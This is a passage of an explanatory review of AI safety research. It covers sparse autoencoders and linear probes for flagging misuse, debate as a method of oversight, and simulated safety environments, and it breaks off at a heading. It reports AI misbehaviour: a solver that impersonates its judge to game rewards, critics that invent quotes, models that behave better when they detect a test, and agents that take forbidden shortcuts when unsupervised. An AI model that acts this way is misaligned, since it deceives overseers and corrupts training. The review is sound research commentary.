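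The benchmark was meant to let clever methods outperform simple ones, but Greenblatt said that really simple methods worked best, and better than the team had expected. He still thinks the motivation was good but criticises the execution, mostly his own. The team took a long time to find settings they liked, and the models of the time were "just very dumb". He isn't confident that the benchmark will produce much value unless Redwood itself follows it up.

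A few months later OpenAI published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Its researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one and measured how much the strong model could outperform the weaker one. Both projects were about how to get a capable model to use what it knows when the people training it have only unreliable labels, and OpenAI's paper cites Redwood's. Shlegeris joked that OpenAI's paper had received "three orders of magnitude more attention or something", and attributed this to its simpler settings and methods. Greenblatt thought much of the difference came from promotion.

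Neither of them had looked into the question, and both are explaining why someone else's paper did better than their own. Shlegeris's explanation is still plausible, because a researcher can repeat OpenAI's basic experiment with any two models and a labelled dataset, while Redwood's benchmark takes more effort to understand. OpenAI's fame must also have helped. Working speed doesn't explain the difference, since Greenblatt said Redwood's project had taken far less time.

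Redwood learned from these projects to try the simplest method first and compare everything else with it. Greenblatt added that complicated methods are hard to justify without very good benchmarks, because a simple method will do about as well on an easy test. Shlegeris thinks they took this too far when designing tasks. They looked for problems that baselines couldn't possibly solve and ended up with weird, abstract ones, when they could have picked ordinary problems where access to a model's internals seemed likely to help.

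### How a sparse autoencoder works

DeepMind's team had invested in a more popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. Each number in a model's activations tends to respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason the activations are hard to read. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features, hoping that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

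It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc · *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec · *f* + *b*_dec

The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, but training pushes most of its entries to zero. A basic version of the training loss is:

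loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ *f_i*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (4, 3), and the decoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly by using the first feature at strength 4 and the second at strength 3, for a penalty of 7λ. It could also use the third feature alone at strength 5, since 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). The penalty would then be 5λ, so the loss is lower with the single feature. Researchers fix the length of each direction, usually at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making directions longer and strengths smaller. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways.

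Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then label it. A feature might respond to French text or to requests for medical advice. Many hoped that a big enough collection of features would give them a readable list of the concepts a model was using, including any its output concealed. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls sparse autoencoders "humanity's best attempt to date" at this, but says they didn't help at all in his own interpretability research.

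However, the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features, so researchers have to hope that the features that minimize it also represent meaningful concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to language models. But the true features of real activations are unknown, so a researcher who sees a convincing label can't tell how many other features the autoencoder missed.

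### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of a practical test of the kind Shlegeris had recommended. They tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data.

The competitor was a linear probe. A probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

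*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Researchers learn *w* and *b* from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. To use the autoencoder for the same job, they train the same kind of classifier on its features *f* instead of the raw activation *x*.

There was good reason to expect the features to outperform a probe. A probe will use anything in the activations that separates its training examples. If most of the harmful examples happen to be short and blunt, it may partly learn to detect short, blunt requests, and then miss a harmful one in a long piece of fiction. A feature that really represents harmful intent should activate in both cases. But the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and a classifier that relies on its features can't use whatever information was lost.

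The features did worse than the linear probes. Smith and colleagues called linear probes "actually really good and cheap". They said the team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment" because of these results and parallel work. They published this as an informal update because they didn't think it would make a good paper.

Some of that parallel work covered many more tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers under conditions where they expected the features to help, such as very little training data or many wrong labels. In every condition, classifiers that used the features did worse on average across the datasets than logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe. The features seemed promising for some other jobs, including spotting poor-quality datasets and finding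 misleading patterns in training data, but simple methods did about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

This group nearly reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of the project, the autoencoders repeatedly showed promising results that vanished once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". An equally hopeful team that put slightly less effort into the baseline would have published a success. The same can happen with any new safety method, since its inventors will naturally spend more time improving it than they spend on its rival.

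### What DeepMind used instead

Google then put linear probes into production. In January 2026, DeepMind researchers published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, on detecting attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. They found that existing probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on very long ones, so they designed new versions that handle long inputs better. They also found that a probe works well in combination with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The researchers write that these findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

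Anthropic reached a similar design with its Constitutional Classifiers, which now rely on a probe to decide which conversations need a closer look. Two frontier developers have therefore adopted a method that reads a model's internal activity, though it is one of the simplest such methods. A probe scores one property that the company chose in advance, without explaining how the model works.

The work on sparse autoencoders may have contributed to DeepMind's use of probes. DeepMind's team learned how well linear probes detect harmful requests by using them as a baseline for sparse autoencoders, and some of the same people later worked on probes for Gemini. But probes are much older than sparse autoencoders, and companies had a commercial reason to want cheap filters, so DeepMind might well have adopted probes anyway.

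In July 2025, Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. Wiblin summarized this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Was it a fair test of sparse autoencoders?

One critic thought the probing experiments tested the wrong hypothesis, which was that a classifier will work better on new data if it depends on a few sensible concepts. He thought this might be false even if sparse autoencoders find those concepts perfectly. He had never seen a strong reason to expect any kind of interpretability to help with this, and was disappointed that researchers kept choosing applications where he thought it was unlikely to help.

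A related argument is that sparse autoencoders are for discovering problems nobody knew about. To train a probe, researchers need to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. If they have both, it is hard to see what could beat training directly on the examples. But if a model has picked up a strange aim during training that nobody has thought of, there are no examples to train a probe on. A researcher with a sparse autoencoder can at least search the features that are active when the model behaves oddly for any that are surprising.

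Anthropic has used the features this way in safety checks before releasing models in 2025 and 2026. According to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, researchers looked for features whose activity on scenarios designed to test the model's behaviour had increased over the course of training. Some of the features that stood out were related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at detecting artificial situations. When the researchers suppressed internal representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model detecting signs of a test, which is useful to know before a release.

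Anthropic was therefore using sparse autoencoders in its testing after DeepMind had largely moved on. The two decisions are compatible because DeepMind asked whether the features improve a filter for a known harm, while Anthropic was looking for things it didn't yet know to filter.

It's less clear that Anthropic needed sparse autoencoders to find them. Greenblatt has followed the company's auditing games, exercises in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to discover it. He said that the successful auditors had mostly noticed that individual features were active and hadn't needed any detailed explanation of the model. He suspects that much weaker tools that someone could have developed quickly would have worked in every case so far. This baseline problem is harder to settle for discovery than for detection. DeepMind could count how many harmful requests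 each method caught, but an auditor who finds a flaw with one tool already knows about it when trying another, so a fair comparison needs separate teams and many different flaws.

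## Why has debate between AI systems not become a standard training method?

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. They can usually do this for a recipe or a short summary, but not for a proof they can't follow. If they pick the answer that looks better, the model will learn to produce answers that look good. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers.

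Debate is a proposed method meant to make training labels more reliable. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization instead tries to train well with unreliable labels.

### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, sets out the rules. Two AI agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. A developer would train a model by having it play both sides many times, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. After training, the model can answer questions directly, so users wouldn't have to wait for a debate.

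The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob challenges her, so she has to say how many are in each half. She correctly says four for 1 to 8, which forces her to say three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. She claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She then claims one in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5.

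The judge checks only that Alice's numbers add up and that one number isn't prime, and never has to count the primes. Because each step halves the range, a debate about the first million numbers would need only about 20 steps.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single agent, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. They call this an analogy, because no real model debates perfectly.

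In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. This was a favourable test for debate because the agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them.

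### What happened when people took the AI systems' place

Researchers could still test the idea on people. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, was studying factored cognition, which means breaking a hard reasoning task into parts small enough that different people or models can do each one without seeing the rest. If this works, people who couldn't assess an expert's whole argument could check it piece by piece.

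Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

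The experiment covered 49 arguments and produced 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With scoring settings that kept false approvals low, accuracy was 65% with quotes alone and 69% with subclaims and quotes. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings it tried gave 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought called the method brittle, mainly because judges disagreed so much about the same step.

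Some arguments failed because the evidence couldn't be broken into short quotes. One expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists, quoting a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details throughout the review showed that they were older, but no short quote did, so the second expert had little to rebut the claim with.

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran full debates between people on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target well above chance because honesty should have a clear advantage if debate is to be safe to rely on.

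Early debates did not work well, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team then required each round to focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters responded by using vague wording and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them. To stop this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, who didn't know what had been said since. If the copy and the opponent gave inconsistent answers, the debater could show this to the judge. When the debaters were human, a teammate could stand in for the copy.

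### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes another problem, which had no such fix. Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he can always tell which half contains the lie, but in some debates he can't tell where the lie is.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it does, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then has two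 long arguments, and each debater insists that the other has made a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But their team built such arguments for every physics question it was studying. In these arguments, the dishonest debater makes many claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Some of the claims are probably false, but neither debater knows which ones.

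Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the judge has time to check ten, the chance of finding the error is 1%. Writing out the whole argument may not be possible either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short while the version a person could follow is far too long for the system to produce.

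Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might still verify some arguments too long for an unaided person to check. But those arguments would have to be fairly small compared with the computation used in training, or able to hold despite a few errors, and many important decisions can't be justified with arguments like these. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be more useful next than more debates between people. Their results show that people can construct such arguments on purpose, but not that a model would learn to do so in training.

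AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty as one of unequal effort, because lying is easy for the dishonest debater while exposing the lie can be very hard for the honest one. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 proposal, is meant to even this out. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of having to find the faulty one. The proof that an honest strategy can win requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't change it. It is unclear how many real arguments are like that, and the proof doesn't show that training will produce an honest strategy.

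### Why Ought built a product instead

Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters (Ought, 2020). One reason was cost. Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant, but wrote in *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) that "human work is too expensive". It still expected that AI systems might need factored cognition or debate to do better than people at forecasting questions, but described both as unproven.

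When members of the public later asked about this choice, Ought said that picking a task for its experiments had been about as hard as picking a method. It could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method or the task was the problem, and they doubted that their findings would hold up in real use. They expected real users to at least show them which tasks mattered, and they also said they liked building things.

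Elicit soon became a tool for reviewing scientific literature, and Ought's *Elicit* reports about 1,500 monthly users in early 2022. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system might first check whether there was a placebo, and then whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought considered this an implementation of factored cognition, so the idea did reach a product. But the idea's own developers put it there, and its immediate purpose was to make a research assistant more useful. Ought also planned to try debate on scientific claims. Elicit has since become an independent company.

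### Debates between language models

Early tests with text gave little reason to adopt debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 study, notes that earlier debates of one or two turns hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy on questions about a story. The study got better results from longer debates between skilled people. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, the researchers hired half of New York University's debating team.

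Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then used language models as the debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge could not. The debaters argued for two different answers to a question about the story over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software marked quotes as verified if they appeared in the story. For comparison, the judge also took part in "consultancy", questioning a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time.

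| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate, but they became less accurate when the researchers did the same with consultants. This is good evidence that telling the truth was easier than lying in this setting.

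However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story, and verified quotes gave them part of it. There is no obvious equivalent of a verified quote for a judge who has all the information but can't understand it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of another 2024 study, also led by Kenton, as more mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

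Recent results with human judges are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't produce a significant improvement. Taking a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining votes helped significantly when the judges were language models. The improvement for people is encouraging, but a judge who is wrong more than 40% of the time would still be a poor source of training data.

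*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests a more direct threat, that a debater could win by exploiting known weaknesses in human judgement. The researchers gave one side rhetorical strategies for doing this in debates with known correct answers. They concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. Pointing out a flaw in an argument helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

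### DeepMind's training experiment

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results from using debate as a training method, its original purpose.

DeepMind started with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model scores the answers instead of a person. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers used the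 correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by adding text that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such text. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up.

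At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right with debate and 72.6% without it. A version rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but the gap was only 4.7 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important, and they have a good argument. On a task where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

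The researchers had to restrict the critic to get these results. In early runs, it won almost every debate by swaying the judge with very long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers limit it. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotes and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

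In another test, the critic was trained to convince the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. It learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge. This is a problem for the claim that lies are harder to defend than the truth, since knowing the truth wasn't enough to win.

Other results from 2026 also suggest that debate helps only under certain conditions. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. According to their summary, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

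### Does any developer use it for public models?

The published evidence suggests that debate is still a research topic at the companies that have worked on it. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, that this or a similar method "could eventually help" train systems to do things people can't. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows that Anthropic was studying debate five years later. Neither document shows that the company behind it trained a public model this way, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed debate under research directions.

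DeepMind's paper is the most informative. Kenton and colleagues believe they were the first to show that full debate training can reduce reward hacking and raise accuracy on problems a capable model hasn't already mastered. They call their results "an encouraging early step", which suggests that Google wasn't already training Gemini with debate. The paper is much weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be using debate without saying so.

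### Theory, cost or timing?

Obfuscated arguments, which are too long for a judge to check, explain why OpenAI's team stopped running debates between people, but probably not why developers don't train with debate now. Companies adopted RLHF even though models can learn to exploit human raters' mistakes, so they don't insist on a guarantee that a training method can't be exploited. The critics in DeepMind's experiment also won with much cruder tactics than obfuscated arguments. Such arguments will matter more if debaters become far more capable than their judges, which is the situation debate was designed for.

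For most of debate's history, timing is a better explanation. In 2018 no language model could debate well, and Kenton and colleagues note that even GPT-4 was not an effective debater in the 2023 experiments. People could still judge much of what chat models wrote, so RLHF was good enough to make useful products. Developers had neither a working version of debate nor an urgent need for one. This is less true in 2026. AI judges are now common in training, and DeepMind's solver started cheating on mathematics problems when its judge was only slightly weak.

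The main obstacle now is probably that debate requires longer training and more complicated software for a small gain. DeepMind had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch of training examples improved the solver, so training took longer to reach its peak. The benefit was about two percentage points in accuracy and more stable training. In mathematics, developers could get a larger gain by checking the final answers automatically, without a judge or critic. Debate would be more valuable for tasks without checkable answers, such as summarising very long documents or doing open-ended research, but DeepMind's mathematics experiment, which is the best evidence for debate, didn't cover these.

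### Is debate early, or have developers rejected it?

OpenAI's team found a serious problem with debate in experiments with people and recommended different kinds of research, some of which DeepMind and AISI have since done. The team didn't test debate on the job it was meant for and then choose something else, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders when linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests, so it didn't reject debate in that sense.

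Defenders can also point out that the results have improved as models have. Debate didn't help judges in the first short experiments, but it did with skilled human debaters in 2023 and with language models in 2024, and it improved training in 2026. These experiments used different tasks and judges, so they don't establish a trend, but they fit the view that debate needed better debaters. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* argued that developers should use debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter", while acknowledging that the evidence came from one domain.

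Waiting for stronger models may improve debates but also make them harder to judge, because stronger models widen the gap in ability between debaters and judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research from 2025 that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

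Eight years after debate was proposed, the explanation that it is still early needs a test that debate could fail. Researchers could choose tasks that have no automatic check but that experts can grade slowly afterwards, then train one model with debate and another with ordinary AI feedback on the same budget. Kenton and colleagues name tasks without automatic checks as an important next step. If debate did no better on these tasks, developers would have a good reason to reject it.

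## What became of the simulated environments built to test safe behaviour?

In the late 2010s, many safety researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Agents trained this way had beaten top players at Go and StarCraft. Researchers worried that a reward rarely covers everything its designer cares about. For example, a robot that earns points only for carrying a box across a room loses none if it breaks a vase on the way.

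Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Partnership on AI each released free software for testing whether agents behave safely in simulated worlds. All of it worked, and standard agents did badly on the tests.

### DeepMind's grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrated eight safety problems with worlds of at most 10 by 10 tiles. The agent learns from a visible reward, but the researchers grade it with a performance function that it never sees. In four of the problems, the reward differs from the performance function because it leaves out something that matters.

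In one world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. On the shortest path, it pushes a box into a corner, where the box stays because the agent can't pull it. On a slightly longer path, it leaves the box where it can later push it back. The reward doesn't depend on the box, but the hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. In another world, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

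Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both agents ignored what happened to the box and used the bucket. In a world where a supervisor sometimes punished a forbidden shortcut, both agents took it whenever the supervisor was away. They also coped badly with small changes. After learning to cross a lava lake by a bridge, they averaged scores of −72.5 and −78.5 when the bridge was moved one tile.

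Leike and colleagues argued that it was fair to grade an agent on a rule it can't see, because designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward. Researchers therefore need agents that follow the spirit of a reward. Training an agent on the hidden score would let it pass, but wouldn't teach researchers how to handle the next omission. Leike and colleagues wanted general methods, and presented the grids as a minimal check that a method could pass without being safe.

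### A reward with a cost limit

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) had more realistic physics and a narrower aim, which was to train agents that stay safe even while learning. Simulated robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes in rooms with danger zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract a fixed penalty for each one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied the software, objected that a designer can't tell beforehand how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on unsafe events instead:

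maximise E[Σ *r_t*] subject to E[Σ *c_t*] ≤ *d*

Here *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, and *c_t* is 1 if the robot acts unsafely at that step and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many episodes. The limit *d* was 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so the robot could act unsafely in up to 2.5% of steps on average.

To enforce the limit, the training algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a penalty that adjusts itself:

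max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ *r_t*] − λ · (E[Σ *c_t*] − *d*)

The symbol θ stands for the agent's parameters. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below.

Suppose a robot's average cost must not exceed 25. It can take a risky route with a reward of 20 and a cost of 60, or a careful one with a reward of 12 and a cost of 10. When λ, the penalty per unit of cost, is zero, the risky route is better. Its cost exceeds the limit, so λ rises, and above 0.16 the careful route becomes better. The cost is then below the limit, so λ falls again. The best solution is to take the risky route 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25. A limit on the average cost therefore still permits some very unsafe episodes.

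Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a multiplier. They also tested CPO, an algorithm designed for constraints. The scores below are averages over 18 environments, with ordinary PPO set to 1:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Unsafe events throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
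| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier kept costs close to the limit, but the agents lost between two thirds and three quarters of their reward. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk. This is a very high alignment tax, though some of it may have come from the algorithms' settings, which Ray and colleagues had tuned by hand and didn't claim were the best possible.

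They also discussed the more basic objection that someone still has to define what counts as unsafe, so a constraint may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They answered that researchers could learn costs from human judgements, as they were already doing with rewards. They also expected a rule such as "don't hit people" to carry over between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular product.

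### Measuring side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game, built for the Partnership on AI, that tests whether an agent can avoid damage it hasn't been told to avoid. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are often in the way and easily destroyed.

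To measure side effects, the software runs the world without the agent for the same length of time. It then runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and compares where the green cells tend to be. Otherwise, changes that would have happened without the agent would count as side effects.

Agents trained with PPO earned 76% of the available points for removing patterns and caused 27% of the possible damage to green cells. When creating patterns, they earned 48% of the points and caused 35% of the possible damage. Wainwright and Eckersley then tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With a moderate penalty, damage in the removal task fell from 27% to 19%, and the agent's score fell from 76% to 70%.

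The penalty failed in worlds that change by themselves. Some levels have "spawners" that keep producing new cells, and the agent lost points for these too, so it scored higher by destroying the spawners than by letting them run. In a task where the agent only had to find the exit, even a small penalty cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making it any safer.

### Attainable utility preservation

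*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) had already proposed a penalty that doesn't refer to a starting state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Breaking a machine in the factory, for example, is a problem for almost anyone who might want to make something there. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue one its designer forgot to mention.

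The agent receives a modified reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ |*Q_i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q_i*(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Each *Q_i* is the score the agent could expect on an extra goal *i* if it took the given action and then did its best to achieve that goal. Here λ is a fixed weight that the designer sets.

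For example, a room could be three tiles high and five wide, with a box on the middle tile and the agent directly above it. The agent gets 1 point for standing on the middle tile. It can step down and push the box against the bottom wall, but it can never push the box back up because it can't get below it. Or it can walk round to the right and push the box one tile to the left, which takes three steps but is reversible.

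Give the agent two extra goals, moving the box one tile to the left and standing in the top-right corner. Each is worth 0.99^*n* if the agent needs *n* steps to achieve it, and 0 if it no longer can. The values after each possible first move are:

| First move | Box one tile to the left | Agent in the top-right corner | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0 |
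| Down, pushing the box to the wall | 0 | 0.961 | 0.50 |
| Right, to walk round | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.01 |

Pushing the box down makes the first goal impossible, so the penalty is (0.961 + 0.010) / (0.961 + 0.970), or about 0.50. The penalties for all three steps of the longer route total only about 0.03. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the paper, the agent scores about 0.66 for the short route and 0.98 for the long one. It therefore takes the long route, although neither extra goal refers to walls or damage.

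Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and five were enough to protect the box in a version of DeepMind's grid. The agent is penalised for becoming more able to achieve these goals as well as less able, because disabling its own off switch would make it better able to achieve nearly any goal. The basic version still failed an off-switch test. It compared one action with one moment of waiting, which missed most of the benefit of disabling the switch because that benefit appeared only some steps later. Turner and colleagues suggest having the agent look several steps ahead.

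### How well did the penalty work in SafeLife?

DeepMind's grids have dozens of possible states and SafeLife has billions, so this was a much harder test. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a small neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, and made that number the only extra goal. They compared the result with ordinary PPO on four tasks:

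| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

AUP's result is most impressive on the task with spawners, where the simple penalty usually left the agent with no reward. But in the removal task and the task with more green cells, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP, though its agents earned less reward.

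The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would do on new ones. Agents with four or eight extra goals did worse than agents with one, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory, and the researchers don't explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. But the extra computing was modest, at 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 6.

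### Who kept the software going?

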